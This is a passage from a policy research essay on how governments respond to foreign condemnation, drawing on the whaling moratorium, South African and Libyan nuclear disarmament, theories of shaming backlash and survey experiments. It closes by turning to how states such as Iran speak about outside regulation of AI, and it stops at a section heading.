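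Governments that give in to condemnation attract less attention than those that defy it. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, argues that most states weighed the advantages and drawbacks of a bomb and decided against it. From the 1950s on, a dozen states seriously considered or pursued one, including Sweden, Canada and Australia. He credits alliances, export controls and the threat of sanctions or force, but suspects that the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons mattered even more. If he is right, stigma works mainly on governments that never build the weapon, and studying only pariahs would miss its main effect.

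Nuclear programs are hard to compare because each state has different enemies. Whaling programs are easier to compare because the International Whaling Commission (IWC) made the same demand of nine states in a single vote in 1982.

### Nine whaling states and one ban

Sakaguchi compares the nine IWC members that were hunting whales commercially when the commission voted for its moratorium. Six stopped without much resistance, but Japan, Norway and Iceland resisted.

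| State | Whales caught in 1982 | Later course |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4,469 | Began research whaling in 1987, resumed commercial whaling in 2019 |
| Soviet Union | 3,223 | Stopped in 1987 but kept its formal objection |
| Norway | 1,963 | Halted in 1987, resumed in 1993 |
| South Korea | 898 | Stopped |
| Brazil | 854 | Stopped, banned whaling permanently in 1987 |
| Iceland | 564 | Halted after 1985, resumed commercial whaling in 2006 |
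| Spain | 150 | Voted for the moratorium, then stopped |
| Peru | 149 | Stopped, joined the opponents of whaling much later |
| Chile | 64 | Stopped, joined the opponents of whaling much later |

The size of the catch doesn't explain which states resisted. The Soviet Union caught more whales than Norway, and Brazil and South Korea each caught more than Iceland. American threats don't explain it either, because all nine states either sold fish to the United States or fished in its waters, and American law allowed the government to block both the imports and the fishing.

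According to Sakaguchi, the difference was how much whaling mattered to each country. Norwegians had eaten whale for centuries. Icelanders exported most of their whale meat, but whaling made up about 1 percent of the economy in a country of 250,000 people. Hardly anyone in the other six countries cared about whaling. Japanese companies had built the whaling stations in Brazil, Chile and Peru and took all the meat. Spain had a single whaling company, which also sold its meat to Japan. South Koreans had started eating whale during the food shortages of the Korean War and had little attachment to it. The Soviet fleet was worn out and losing money.

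Most of these governments stopped whaling without changing their minds about it. Chile, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union still sometimes sided with Japan and Norway at the IWC. Only Spain and Brazil soon became leading opponents of whaling, and in both countries campaigners had tried to win public support. In December 1981 a large majority of the Spanish parliament ordered the country's IWC delegation to support a moratorium, and Spain became the only whaling state to vote for one. After Brazil returned to democracy in 1985, campaigners there used money from the conservation group WWF to try to change how Brazilians thought about whales. Two years later the government permanently banned whaling.

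The United States was threatening Spain with sanctions at about the same time, so the campaign there was not the only pressure. But fear of sanctions would explain only why the government stopped its own whalers, not why it led the campaign against other countries' whalers.

### The reverse spiral

The "spiral model" of human rights scholars Thomas Risse and Kathryn Sikkink describes how outside pressure can change a government's beliefs as well as its behavior. Campaigners get powerful states to threaten a repressive government, which makes a few concessions to avoid sanctions. Once it has publicly accepted the norm, it can no longer dismiss criticism as outside interference and has to answer it. After years of making excuses and promises, it comes to believe in the norm.

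Sakaguchi objects that Risse and his colleagues tested the model only on norms that hardly anyone openly rejects. Few governments defend torture in principle, but many people see nothing wrong with whaling. When the norm is in dispute, he expects a reverse spiral, in which the state complies outwardly to avoid material losses while its hostility to the norm grows with each new threat. He takes the mechanism from Brehm's reactance theory.

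In his account, a country's response to pressure depends on two opposing forces. "Resistance power" is the strength of reactance in the country, which rises with the value people place on the threatened freedom. The "power to gain consent" is the campaigners' ability to persuade. His first hypothesis is that a country can come to accept the norm, even under heavy pressure, if the power to gain consent is greater. This may be because people hardly value the freedom or because the campaigners have good arguments. His second hypothesis is that the same pressure drives a country further from the norm if resistance power is greater. This requires that people value the freedom at least somewhat and that the campaigners have failed to persuade them.

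Campaigners persuade more easily when they attach a new demand to something people already believe, which is called grafting. The landmine campaign grafted its ban onto the older rule that armies must spare civilians. American opponents of whaling argued that whales were intelligent and sociable, almost like people, and therefore deserved humane treatment. A record of humpback whale songs, released in 1970, went platinum and greatly helped their campaign.

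Anti-whaling campaigners made little effort to persuade people in Norway, Iceland and Japan. Greenpeace didn't open an office in Norway until 1988, six years after the vote, and as of 2013 had none in Iceland. Sakaguchi thinks the reason was money. Campaign groups depend on donations, and economic pressure cost much less than years of persuading people who might never agree. Greenpeace also had a rule against starting campaigns it didn't expect to win.

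### Norway and Iceland under pressure

Norway's government showed little defiance at first. It lodged an objection to the moratorium, but about 16 percent of Norway's seafood exports went to the United States in 1985, and the country bought too little American seafood to retaliate if the United States restricted them. Prime Minister Gro Harlem Brundtland doubted the scientific case for whaling. A crewman from the Lofoten islands complained that politicians were lecturing whalers about ecology. Norway halted commercial whaling in 1987 and also stopped research whaling in 1991 under American pressure.

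Norway's government changed course in 1992. The IWC's scientists had unanimously recommended a cautious new method for setting catch limits and estimated that the northeast Atlantic had about 86,700 minke whales, but the commission still refused to adopt the method. Brundtland announced that Norway would resume whaling and said, "We are prepared for the storm ahead." The United States then took the first formal step toward sanctions, Greenpeace organized a boycott of Norwegian seafood, and Sea Shepherd sank a whaling boat.

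Domestic criticism of whaling faded. In a 1993 poll, 70 percent of Norwegians supported whaling, and parliament endorsed the decision unanimously. Foreign Minister Johan Jørgen Holst said that small countries had to resist pressure from major powers. The government estimated that boycotts would cost Norway more than whaling would earn.

Iceland was more vulnerable, because seafood made up about 70 percent of its exports. The fishing industry did not want Iceland to object to the moratorium, and in February 1983 parliament decided by 29 votes to 28 not to do so. Iceland began research whaling a few years later. In 1988 Greenpeace persuaded many supermarkets and restaurants in Germany and the United States to stop buying Icelandic fish. By February 1989 support for whaling had fallen to 46.7 percent, the lowest on record, with 38.5 percent opposed. That year the government announced that it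 would suspend the hunt.

In March 1989, however, Greenpeace's Danish branch said it would campaign against Icelandic fishing itself, to leave more food for the whales. The announcement enraged Icelanders, and their government stopped treating Greenpeace as a negotiating partner. In 1992 Iceland left the IWC because the commission refused to adopt the new method for setting catch limits. By 1998, 81 percent of Icelanders wanted to resume whaling, more than ever before.

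### Would persuasion have worked?

Sakaguchi concludes that campaigners caused their own failure in Norway, Iceland and Japan, and that persuasion would have worked better in the long run. The nine cases can't show this, because campaigners ran long, serious campaigns to persuade the public only in countries where people cared little about whaling. It is therefore unclear whether such a campaign would have ended whaling in Norway, or whether Spain would have stopped without one.

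The states that resisted also valued whaling more from the start. Reactance theory predicts that such states would resist more, but ordinary self-interest would also explain it, since any government fights harder for something it values. Sakaguchi does not measure resistance power separately from the resistance it is supposed to explain, so his model is hard to disprove.

Norway is the best evidence that more than self-interest was involved, because its government resumed whaling while expecting to lose money. Pride could explain this, but so could concern for reputation, since a country that lives partly from the sea might fear that giving in over whales would invite demands about its fish. Holst's remark about small countries fits both explanations. The 70 percent figure is weaker evidence because Sakaguchi gives no earlier Norwegian poll to compare it with.

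Iceland's polls fit his argument less well than he suggests. Support for whaling was at its lowest recorded level during the boycott, which helped stop the hunt. Whaling did not resume until 2003, partly because Japan, the only foreign buyer, refused meat from countries outside the IWC. Still, economic pressure worked at least temporarily in a country that valued whaling.

Support may have recovered, as reactance theory would predict, because Greenpeace had threatened the fishing industry, which Icelanders could not do without. But the boycott was long over by 1998, so support may instead have fallen when whaling endangered jobs and risen again when it no longer did. A poll from the spring of 1989, when the boycott was still on and the new threat was fresh, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

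### How Iceland's defiance faded

Support among Icelanders for hunting fin whales fell from 56.9 percent in 2013 to 33.2 percent in May 2022, while opposition rose from 17.1 percent to 35 percent, according to *As fin whale hunt in Iceland resumes* (2022) by IFAW, an animal welfare group that campaigns against whaling. This change shows that Sakaguchi was at least partly wrong when he wrote in 2013 that it was "just too late" to win over the public in the three countries.

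The 2022 figures come from *Viðhorf til hvalveiða* (2022), the polling company Maskína's online survey of 957 people drawn at random from the national register. A conservation group paid for it, but the questions were neutral. Only 15.5 percent of people under 30 favored the hunt, compared with 45 percent of people aged 60 and over. More than half thought whaling mattered little to the economy, and 64.3 percent thought it harmed Iceland's reputation.

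Support has not fallen much further since then. Species Unite's *Iceland Is Back to Slaughtering Whales*, from another campaign group, reports a new poll in which 33 percent supported the fin whale hunt and 41 percent opposed it. Daily Times' *Whaling opposition rises in Iceland as govt ban looms* reports higher opposition in a poll on whaling in general, with 51 percent opposed and 29 percent in favor.

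On September 9, 2026, Iceland's government said it would submit a whaling bill in February 2027 and was particularly considering a permanent ban. Iceland Review's *Iceland Government to Propose Permanent Commercial Whaling Ban* (2026) presents the ban as settled, while a later report, AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026), describes it as one of several options. The coalition has a majority in parliament, but the plan has already been delayed once. In June, Euronews (2026) expected the bill that autumn. Hvalur, the last company hunting fin whales in Iceland, holds a five-year license from 2024 and had killed 80 fin whales in the 2026 season by the day of the announcement.

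The declining market probably did much to weaken support. Hvalur sold mainly to Japan, where demand is falling and a new factory ship has increased the domestic supply. Iceland had no hunt in 2024 or 2025, partly because it would not have been profitable enough, according to South China Morning Post's *Iceland resumes whale hunt amid protest* (2026). Norway's whalers depend less on foreign buyers because Norwegians eat whale themselves.

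Opponents of whaling also gained allies inside Iceland who earned money from living whales. IFAW worked with whale-watching companies in Reykjavik to discourage tourists from eating whale meat. This is close to the persuasion that Sakaguchi had recommended, and Iceland is now the closest there is to a test of it in a country that once valued whaling. Some of the moral arguments seem to have persuaded people. The government received 383 comments on a review of its whaling law in May 2025, and many called for an end to whaling on grounds of animal welfare, biodiversity and ethics, according to Samráðsgátt stjórnvalda's *Skýrsla starfshóps um lagaumgjörð hvalveiða* (2025). But people who write to a ministry don't represent the public as a whole, and the campaign was most successful while whaling was losing its economic value anyway.

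Foreign governments kept disapproving of Icelandic whaling. The United States has had diplomatic measures in place against Iceland over it since 2014, according to IFAW's *Countdown begins* (2026). But nothing in those years threatened the fishing industry as Greenpeace had in 1989. Defiance may have faded because defending whaling no longer meant defending anything important to Icelanders.

In August 2026 Iceland held a referendum on whether to resume talks on joining the European Union. Because the EU opposes commercial whaling, the vote tested whether whaling was still a symbol of independence. IFAW notes that some people saw whaling as part of the country's independence, and it suspected Hvalur's owner of resuming the hunt partly to influence the vote. Icelanders rejected the talks by 52.8 percent to 47.2 percent, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland votes against EU membership talks*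 (2026). Eleven days later the government announced its whaling bill anyway. Only about a third of Icelanders supported the fin whale hunt, so many who voted against the talks cannot have thought that independence required killing whales.

### South Africa's secret bombs

South Africa was already an outcast because of apartheid when its government began work on a nuclear weapon in the 1970s. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a test site in the Kalahari Desert. After several governments protested, South Africa abandoned the site and denied that it wanted a bomb. It then secretly built six. Its leaders planned to reveal the bombs only in a crisis, first privately to Western governments, hoping to frighten them into helping.

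F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and soon ordered the program to end. Engineers took the bombs apart, and South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. On March 24, 1993, de Klerk told parliament that the weapons had existed. International inspectors then checked the records and facilities and found nothing that contradicted his account of the dismantling.

The stigma of apartheid gave de Klerk one reason to disarm, because he wanted to end South Africa's isolation and a secret arsenal would have made that harder. Cuban troops were also leaving Angola under an agreement of December 1988, which removed the main military threat the bombs were meant to deter. Many observers also suspect that white leaders didn't want to hand nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress (ANC), which was likely to win a free election. All of this happened within about two years, so we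 can't tell from this case how much stigma contributed. Still, a pariah did give up a finished arsenal, and the case suggests that Harkavy's isolated states could lose their reason for a bomb as their isolation and insecurity eased.

Secrecy made South Africa's disarmament much easier. Most South Africans had never heard of the bombs, so de Klerk did not have to explain giving up a source of national pride. The government had held no parades for the scientists and had asked nobody to go hungry for the program. Kim Jong Un would have far more to explain if he disarmed. De Klerk also revealed the bombs only after engineers had dismantled them, so his opponents could not campaign to keep them.

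Secrecy does not make a government disarm, however. Israel has never officially acknowledged its nuclear weapons and has kept them for more than half a century. A secret program can also become a national symbol after it is exposed, as Iran's enrichment program did. Iran's enemies publicized the discovery of the Natanz plant while the plant still existed, so Iran's leaders had something to defend. De Klerk disclosed South Africa's program only after it had ended, and he could present its end as his own achievement.

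The political transition also mattered. If the bomb had become a symbol in South Africa, it would probably have stood for white rule, and the ANC had campaigned against the program from exile, so the government elected in 1994 had no reason to regret its loss. South African diplomats took pride in representing the first country to build nuclear weapons and then give them all up, and in 1995 they helped win agreement to extend the NPT indefinitely. Even so, later governments kept the highly enriched uranium from the bombs and refused American requests to part with it, unwilling to let a foreign government decide what nuclear material they could own.

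### Libya's bargain

Libya disarmed without a change of ruler. Muammar Gaddafi had said publicly that the Arabs needed an atomic bomb, although Libya belonged to the NPT and denied building one. From the mid-1990s his officials secretly bought centrifuges and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. They were still far from a weapon in December 2003, when Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs.

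Like South Africa, Libya had become a pariah mainly for something other than a forbidden technology. Libyan agents were accused of planting the bomb that destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland in 1988 and killed 270 people, and the UN imposed sanctions in 1992. Gaddafi had oil money and friends, which Adler-Nissen thinks a state needs for lasting defiance. In 1998 African governments resolved to stop observing parts of the sanctions. Gaddafi still gave way, so a government with the means to defy will not necessarily do so.

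Fear of invasion is one explanation for Libya's decision. Libyan officials approached British intelligence in March 2003, as American and British forces prepared to invade Iraq, and in October the United States and its allies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Officials in George W. Bush's administration credited the Iraq war. But Martin Indyk, who had taken part in secret talks with Libya under President Clinton, said Libyan negotiators had offered in 1999 to give up weapons programs. By then Gaddafi wanted foreign investment and an end to the sanctions. The invasion may have sped up a decision he was already moving toward.

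The bargain also spared Gaddafi's pride by letting Libya comply, as Iran did in 2015, without sincerely admitting wrongdoing. Libya's foreign ministry said the country was acting of its own free will and setting an example for the Middle East, and Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, praised the decision. Libya accepted responsibility for its officials' actions in the Lockerbie bombing and paid compensation, but its prime minister said soon afterward that it had only bought peace.

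Gaddafi regained much of his standing. Blair visited him in 2004, the United States restored full diplomatic relations in 2006, and Libya took a seat on the UN Security Council in 2008. In 2011, Libyans rose against him, NATO aircraft bombed his forces, and rebels killed him. The Western governments were responding to his attacks on the uprising, and had never promised to protect him from his own people. In the first days of the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry concluded that the West had talked Libya into disarming so that it could attack the country.

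## What surveys and experiments show about foreign condemnation

Libya, Iceland and South Africa faced condemnation along with sanctions, boycotts or a change in their enemies, so their histories can't show what condemnation does by itself. Survey experiments come closer because researchers randomly choose which participants read that foreigners have condemned their country, then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in their answers almost certainly comes from what they read.

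An experiment like this can measure support for the condemned practice or for the leader behind it, but not what the government will do. Voters may admire a president for standing up to foreigners and still dislike the policy, and a government may drop a policy that its voters like. People who claim that shaming "backfires" often have evidence about only one of these three outcomes.

### Why governments condemn their rivals

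The political scientist Rochelle Terman set out the most developed theory of when condemnation backfires in her 2023 book, *The Geopolitics of Shaming*. She begins with the accuser, which risks losing trade or military cooperation when it criticizes a friendly government. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the Saudi government threatened economic retaliation against the United States, and neither Trump nor Biden seriously punished Saudi Arabia. In an essay for Public Seminar, Terman adds that many Muslim governments have kept quiet about China's treatment of the Uyghurs for fear of retribution.

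Condemning a rival is much less risky, and it can benefit the accuser even if the rival changes nothing. The accuser's own voters may approve, and the rival may lose standing. An accuser that mainly wants to damage a rival may prefer the offense to continue, because each new offense is another chance to condemn the rival.

A government accused by a rival has no friendship to save by giving in, and it can plausibly tell its citizens that the accusation is a political attack. Terman concludes that governments shame most often where shaming is least likely to work. This part of her theory doesn't require wounded pride, since a calculating government would also ignore easy criticism from a rival. She needs pride only to explain her further claim that condemnation can make the offense worse. She argues that people resent foreigners telling them what to do, so they reward leaders who resist and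 punish leaders who give in.

A condemned government can comply, deflect or defy, as Aloisi explains in a review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2024). A government that complies changes its behavior but needn't admit any wrong, so compliance is broader than stigma recognition. Libya, for example, complied in 2003 while insisting that it was acting freely. Deflecting means playing down or justifying the behavior. Defying means openly disregarding the norm, and sometimes breaking it more often. Terman's dissertation, *Backlash* (2016), defines defiance more strictly, as an increase in the offending behavior that results from a proud reaction to the accuser. By that definition, Japan's growing research whaling was defiance only if the growth came from pride rather than from the Fisheries Agency's interest in its budget.

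If resisting foreigners wins support at home, a leader may offend them on purpose. Terman thinks this probably happened with Russia's law against "gay propaganda", according to CISAC's *State shaming often ineffective*, an interview by the Stanford research center where she then worked. Western governments condemned the law, and she thinks Vladimir Putin became more popular. But the law might have pleased conservative Russians even without the condemnation. Her dissertation gives a smaller and clearer example. In 2015 the European Union decided to label goods from the territories Israel occupies. Soon afterward Israel's ambassador to Washington, Ron Dermer, sent holiday gifts made in the occupied West Bank and Golan Heights, and told the recipients that he was responding to Israel's enemies. The gifts would have made little sense without the EU's decision, but Israel lost almost nothing by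 sending them.

Uganda is Terman's best-known example of condemnation backfiring, though it doesn't fit her theory perfectly. In 2009 a Ugandan legislator introduced a bill against homosexuality that, in some versions, included the death penalty. Western governments condemned it and suspended aid. Parliament eventually passed it, and President Yoweri Museveni, who, by Terman's account, had wanted a milder law, signed it in 2014 in front of the international press. The constitutional court then struck the law down because too few legislators had been present for the vote. Terman suspects that Museveni used the court to get rid of the law without appearing to give in.

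Western donors were Uganda's partners and had leverage over it, so their criticism should have worked better than a rival's. Terman's answer is that Ugandans did not share the norm. She expects shaming to work best when the accuser is a strong ally and both sides already accept the norm. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because one can always explain a failure between allies by saying they didn't really share the norm.

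### Friends, rivals and identical advice

The best evidence that the accuser's identity matters comes from the UN's Universal Periodic Review. Every few years, each member state receives recommendations on its human rights record from other governments and must say publicly which ones it accepts. Terman and Voeten (2018) found that governments accepted recommendations from their strategic partners more often than substantially identical ones from other states. This largely rules out the content of the recommendations as the explanation. But a government can accept a partner's recommendation out of courtesy and then not act on it.

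Terman's main case study shows why it matters which outcome one measures. In 2010, Western governments and campaigners took up the case of Sakineh Mohammadi Ashtiani, whom an Iranian court had sentenced to death by stoning for adultery. In response, Iranian officials defended the stoning law as essential to their religious authenticity and political autonomy, according to Keen's (2025) review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming*. Then Brazil, which was on good terms with Iran, offered her asylum, and Iran did not stone her. In an interview for the University of Chicago's *Why Shaming Other Countries Often Backfires*, Terman credits Brazil's pressure. But Brazil's president might never have heard of Ashtiani without the Western campaign. The campaign may therefore have helped to save her while making officials more attached to the stoning law.

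Terman also surveyed Americans. Some read about a human rights organization criticizing other countries for abuses in criminal justice, while others read the same text with the United States as the target. The second group was less willing to support or donate to such an organization, less supportive of human rights in general, and more nationalistic. They also rated their own country's record more highly. This shows that fairly mild criticism can provoke people who have no stake in the practice. But because the comparison group read about criticism of other countries, the survey doesn't show how Americans would have answered without reading any criticism. Reading about other countries' abuses may have made some people more supportive of human rights.

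### Contempt and anger

Terman explains why leaders gain by resisting. In *Backlash against human rights shaming* (2019), the political scientist Jack Snyder explains why their followers are angry. He distinguishes guilt, which people feel about a bad act, from shame, which they feel about a flaw in themselves. People can make amends for an act but may see no way to repair a flaw in their character, so shame easily turns into despair, concealment or anger at whoever exposed the flaw.

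Snyder argues that groups react in much the same way, because people draw part of their self-esteem from their group's standing. When outsiders attack a common custom, the people who practice it take the attack as contempt for themselves and may fear for their independence. Religious and political leaders can use the resulting anger to recruit followers. If they build movements and institutions around it, the resistance can last long after the original insult.

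Critics can shame a whole population without meaning to. Snyder looked at the ten most recent Human Rights Watch reports as of March 2019. The organization's policy is to criticize officials and individual abusers rather than nations. But in all ten cases, he judged that the abuses reflected attitudes common among ordinary people, such as prejudice against a minority or neglect of the disabled. People who shared those attitudes could easily have felt that the reports were about them.

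His most concrete evidence comes from Kenya, where British churches tried to end female genital cutting in the 1920s and 1930s. By the end of the century, the rate had fallen to 35 percent in the Kabare area, where clergy had discussed the practice with parishioners, but had stayed at about 60 percent in Kigare, where clergy had shamed and excommunicated people. This comparison is only suggestive, because two places can diverge for many reasons over seventy years.

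Snyder recommends criticism that is respectful, concerns the act rather than the offender's character, and leaves the offender a way back into good standing. It should come from members of the offender's group or from outsiders the group respects. Critics should remind everyone of the standard instead of singling out one offender, and compare a country with its own past rather than with its rivals. He also thinks practical help often works better than moral argument. For example, some Indian police officers said they had to torture detainees because the local courts were so dysfunctional, and working courts would at least remove that excuse.

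Critics need not abandon shame entirely. Snyder describes how Chinese nationalists helped end foot-binding by arguing that it made China look backward to the rest of the world. The message was humiliating, but it came from people who wanted their country to be strong. Snyder is also careful about reading emotion into official statements. China's indignant replies to criticism of its human rights record look like a reaction to feeling shamed, but he notes that they could equally be calculated public relations.

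### One sentence from two critics

In *Citizens and Condemnation* (2018), Gruffydd-Jones tested whether the accuser's identity affects how ordinary people respond to foreign criticism. He surveyed 1,200 people in China online in February 2016. One group read that an American spokeswoman had criticized women's rights in China and said that the Chinese government "must improve" them. Another group read the same words from a spokeswoman for the African Union, and a third read nothing. He then asked whether women's rights in China were good enough and whether participants would sign a petition to improve them.

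American criticism made people more satisfied with women's rights. Their measured grievances fell by about 6.6 percentage points compared with the group that had read nothing, and willingness to sign the petition fell by 7.7 points. Criticism from the African Union had no effect on grievances. The American effect was stronger among people with more national pride and among those who distrusted American policy toward China. People who liked the United States were, if anything, more affected, so dislike of America does not explain the effect.

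Material interest can't easily explain this, since participants gained nothing from poor women's rights and many of the women stood to lose from them. In 100 interviews that spring, many people told Gruffydd-Jones that the United States made such comments only to attack China. They often dismissed the African Union as hypocritical too, but without the same hostility, so hypocrisy alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

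The backlash to American criticism also disappeared after a simple clarification. At the end of the survey, participants who had read criticism learned that the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government rather than the Chinese people, and then answered the question about women's rights again. The result supports Snyder's advice to criticize rulers without accusing their people. It is less certain than the main result, because participants answered the same question twice and may have reconsidered for other reasons.

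The Chinese government seems to understand which foreign criticism is useful to it. Gruffydd-Jones found that People's Daily reported at least 228 instances of foreign human rights pressure between 1979 and 2011, some so obscure that few readers would otherwise have heard of them. In the four weeks after a clash with the United States, the newspaper reported far more American pressure than at other times. But when Turkish ministers used the word "genocide" about China's crackdown in Xinjiang in 2009, state media did not report it. An accusation from a country with close ties to the Uyghurs would have been harder to present as an American plot.

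The experiment measured reactions within minutes of a single short message, so it can't show that years of American criticism have made Chinese citizens content. Gruffydd-Jones cites two studies across many countries that found the opposite, with people thinking less of their government's human rights record in the year after foreigners shamed it. *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability* (Schmidt 2025) also cites survey experiments by Guess and Coppock that found evidence inconsistent with backlash.

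### When shaming worked: the Paris Agreement

Americans reacted differently to foreign criticism of their climate policy. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz (2022) ran four experiments on American adults. In the first, 2,884 people read about a future in which the United States joined the Paris climate agreement and pledged to cut its carbon emissions by 25 percent. Depending on the version they read, it then cut them by 25 percent, by 5 percent or not at all. Half the participants also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed. The table shows the share who approved of the government's actions.

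| What the government did | Approval without shaming | Approval with shaming |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 percent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 percent | 73% | 70% |

Shaming greatly reduced approval only for the half-hearted policy, in which the government kept a fifth of its promise. Tingley and Tomz think this is because people had mixed feelings about that policy and critics could sway them. Few people approved of doing nothing even without foreign criticism, so approval had little room to fall. Without shaming, a government that kept its whole promise instead of a fifth of it gained 9 points of approval. When foreigners shamed the government only if it fell short, the gain was about 30 points.

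Part of the fall in approval may have come from the reminder of a broken promise. Participants who read the shaming message about the 5 percent cut also read that their government was violating its commitments, which the others had to work out for themselves. An American critic who pointed this out might have had a similar effect. Still, approval fell by 22 points, and by 15 points even among Republicans, when it should have risen if Americans reliably resented foreign criticism.

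The fourth experiment varied who did the shaming. Approval fell by 13 to 19 points whether the critics were allies, other countries or both, and Tingley and Tomz found no systematic difference. This was a weak test of Terman's claim about rivals, although the result appears to contradict it. The message mentioned only "countries that were not US allies", which describes Switzerland as well as Russia. A statement from the Chinese government would have been a fairer test.

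The Chinese and American studies also asked different questions. Gruffydd-Jones asked Chinese respondents about conditions in their country, while Tingley and Tomz asked Americans whether they approved of what a government had done. People probably find it easier to admit that an administration broke a promise than that their country treats women badly. The Chinese effect disappeared when the spokeswoman blamed only the government, which fits this explanation.

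### What a government can say in reply

Tingley and Tomz also tested replies from the accused government. In one version, the government said that the other countries were right, apologized and promised to do more. This reduced the damage from shaming after a 5 percent cut from 22 points to 8. In another version, it said that other countries had no right to meddle and were trying to hurt or control the United States. This reduced the damage only to 16 points. On average, apology protected the government much better than defiance did, which counts against the idea that the public rewards leaders for standing firm.

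But leaders don't necessarily care about the average citizen. Defiance reduced the damage among Republicans and independents but backfired among Democrats, so a president who relied on Republican votes might still have chosen it. *Strategies of Contestation*, a survey experiment on violations of the rules on torture, trade and chemical weapons, similarly concludes that governments can turn accusations of breaking international rules to political advantage, but that their supporters' foreign policy views limit what governments can say.

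In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions*, researchers report that human rights organizations can effectively counter the charge that their criticism is racist by including anti-racist language in it. Praise may be even safer than criticism worded this way. *Catching flies with vinegar or honey?* tested support for joining an imaginary treaty against explosive weapons and found that praise from other countries increased support, while shaming did not.

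None of these results shows that condemnation makes a leader more popular. Gruffydd-Jones measured grievances about women's rights. Tingley and Tomz measured approval of a policy, and they suspect the effect on approval of a particular politician would have been smaller, because people judge politicians on much besides climate. The idea that a leader benefits from foreign condemnation therefore rests mainly on cases such as Uganda and Russia, where it is hard to know how popular the leader would have been without it.

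Loyalty to a leader under sanctions is poor evidence of wounded pride, because sanctions may strengthen a leader even if nobody feels insulted. Keen points out that a sanctioned government can blame foreigners for its people's suffering, and that shortages make people more dependent on official favors.

### What governments do after foreigners condemn them

The effect of foreign condemnation on governments' conduct is hard to measure, because foreigners usually condemn the governments that are already behaving worst. If abuses continue afterward, it can look as though the condemnation caused them. Schmidt avoided this problem by studying the UN's periodic reviews of countries, whose timing he could treat as random because the UN set it by lottery.

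He found that reviewed governments granted more amnesties to political opponents and put more of their own officials on trial for past abuses. They also set up fewer truth commissions, perhaps because these might have uncovered more. The reviews neither improved nor worsened governments' overall respect for human rights, and Schmidt found no sign of a backlash across a wide range of measures. These findings are stronger evidence about how governments act than a handful of striking cases. But every UN member goes through the review, so it carries much less stigma than a campaign against one country. The absence of a backlash may support Snyder's advice to hold everyone to the same standard.

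Other research, without random assignment, also links outside scrutiny with better conduct. A study of monitoring from 1976 to 2017, described in OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool*, found that many countries had lowered their risk of new abuses by 30 percent. Its author thinks the threat of exposure deters officials before they commit abuses. This effect would be easy to miss in a study of condemnation, because nobody condemns an abuse that never happens. *For better or worse* (2021) found that a combination of criticism and praise was associated with better protection of human rights later. Research on human rights organizations, summarized in openDemocracy's *Shaming and blaming*, found that their public criticism changes governments' practices only under the right conditions.

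The type of government also matters. Hendrix and Wong, in *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty?* (2012), found that autocracies were more sensitive to shaming than democracies. They argue that citizens of democracies already hear about abuses from opposition parties and the press, so foreign criticism adds less. Terman argues that democracies may also be defiant because elected leaders have more to lose by seeming to give in. Gruffydd-Jones's findings complicate Hendrix and Wong's argument, because an autocracy can choose which foreign criticism its citizens hear. But an autocrat may also make a concession for reasons that have little to do with public opinion.

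In September 1993, China released its most famous dissident, Wei Jingsheng, six months early, nine days before the vote on the host of the 2000 Olympics, which Beijing hoped to win. Gruffydd-Jones notes that many people took this as proof that China gives in to foreign pressure. The Olympics went to Sydney, and the police arrested Wei again the following spring. The government had made a temporary concession to win the Games rather than accepting the norm behind the pressure.

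### Would people defend a useful technology the same way?

Most of this research concerns abuses that ordinary people have little reason to want. But people would lose something by giving up a technology that they use at work or expect to make their country richer. An experiment on such a technology would therefore need a group that learns about the losses from a ban without reading any foreign condemnation. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a practical objection for defiance.

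The climate experiments come closest to this situation, because cutting emissions also costs people money. Participants who read about a cut learned that it would raise energy prices by 4 or 10 percent, and foreign shaming still made them less satisfied with the smaller cut. So people don't automatically side with their government when foreigners criticize something that benefits them. But most participants already thought their government should act on climate change, and it had publicly promised to. Critics of a technology would have a harder task in a country that had promised nothing and whose citizens saw little wrong with the technology. Tingley and Tomz warn that shaming may work differently on other issues, and suggest that its effect may depend on whether the critics' demands threaten a country's sovereignty.

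The Chinese experiment suggests a different danger. More than half of the people who read no criticism thought women's rights in China were a problem, but American criticism made that view less common. Concern about a technology could fade in the same way if a rival government voiced it, especially one developing the technology itself. People already asking for safeguards might then find it harder to win support.

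An effect of six or seven points on a single question does not show that a technology has become a national symbol. In the Iranian study of sacred values, money and threats backfired only among the small minority who refused to trade away the nuclear energy program. That minority may matter more than a slight change in average opinion, particularly if it includes the people who run the program. Ordinary survey experiments are poorly suited to testing this because they seldom include enough generals, scientists or ministers to compare.

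## How governments already speak of AI and outside pressure: Iran, China and the United States

Some of the people who would decide how to respond to a campaign against frontier AI have already said what they think of outside control. The clearest example comes from Iran, where Ayatollah Khamenei told the new president, Masoud Pezeshkian, and his cabinet on August 27, 2024 that the country had to master AI before other countries created an agency like the IAEA to regulate it.

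No government has yet become a pariah for building frontier AI. Iran, China and the United States have been responding to other pressures, such as sanctions, bombs, denial controls, accusations of theft and proposals for international rules. Their statements show which arguments officials have ready, but not how officials would respond to being stigmatized for AI.

### Khamenei's warning about an AI agency

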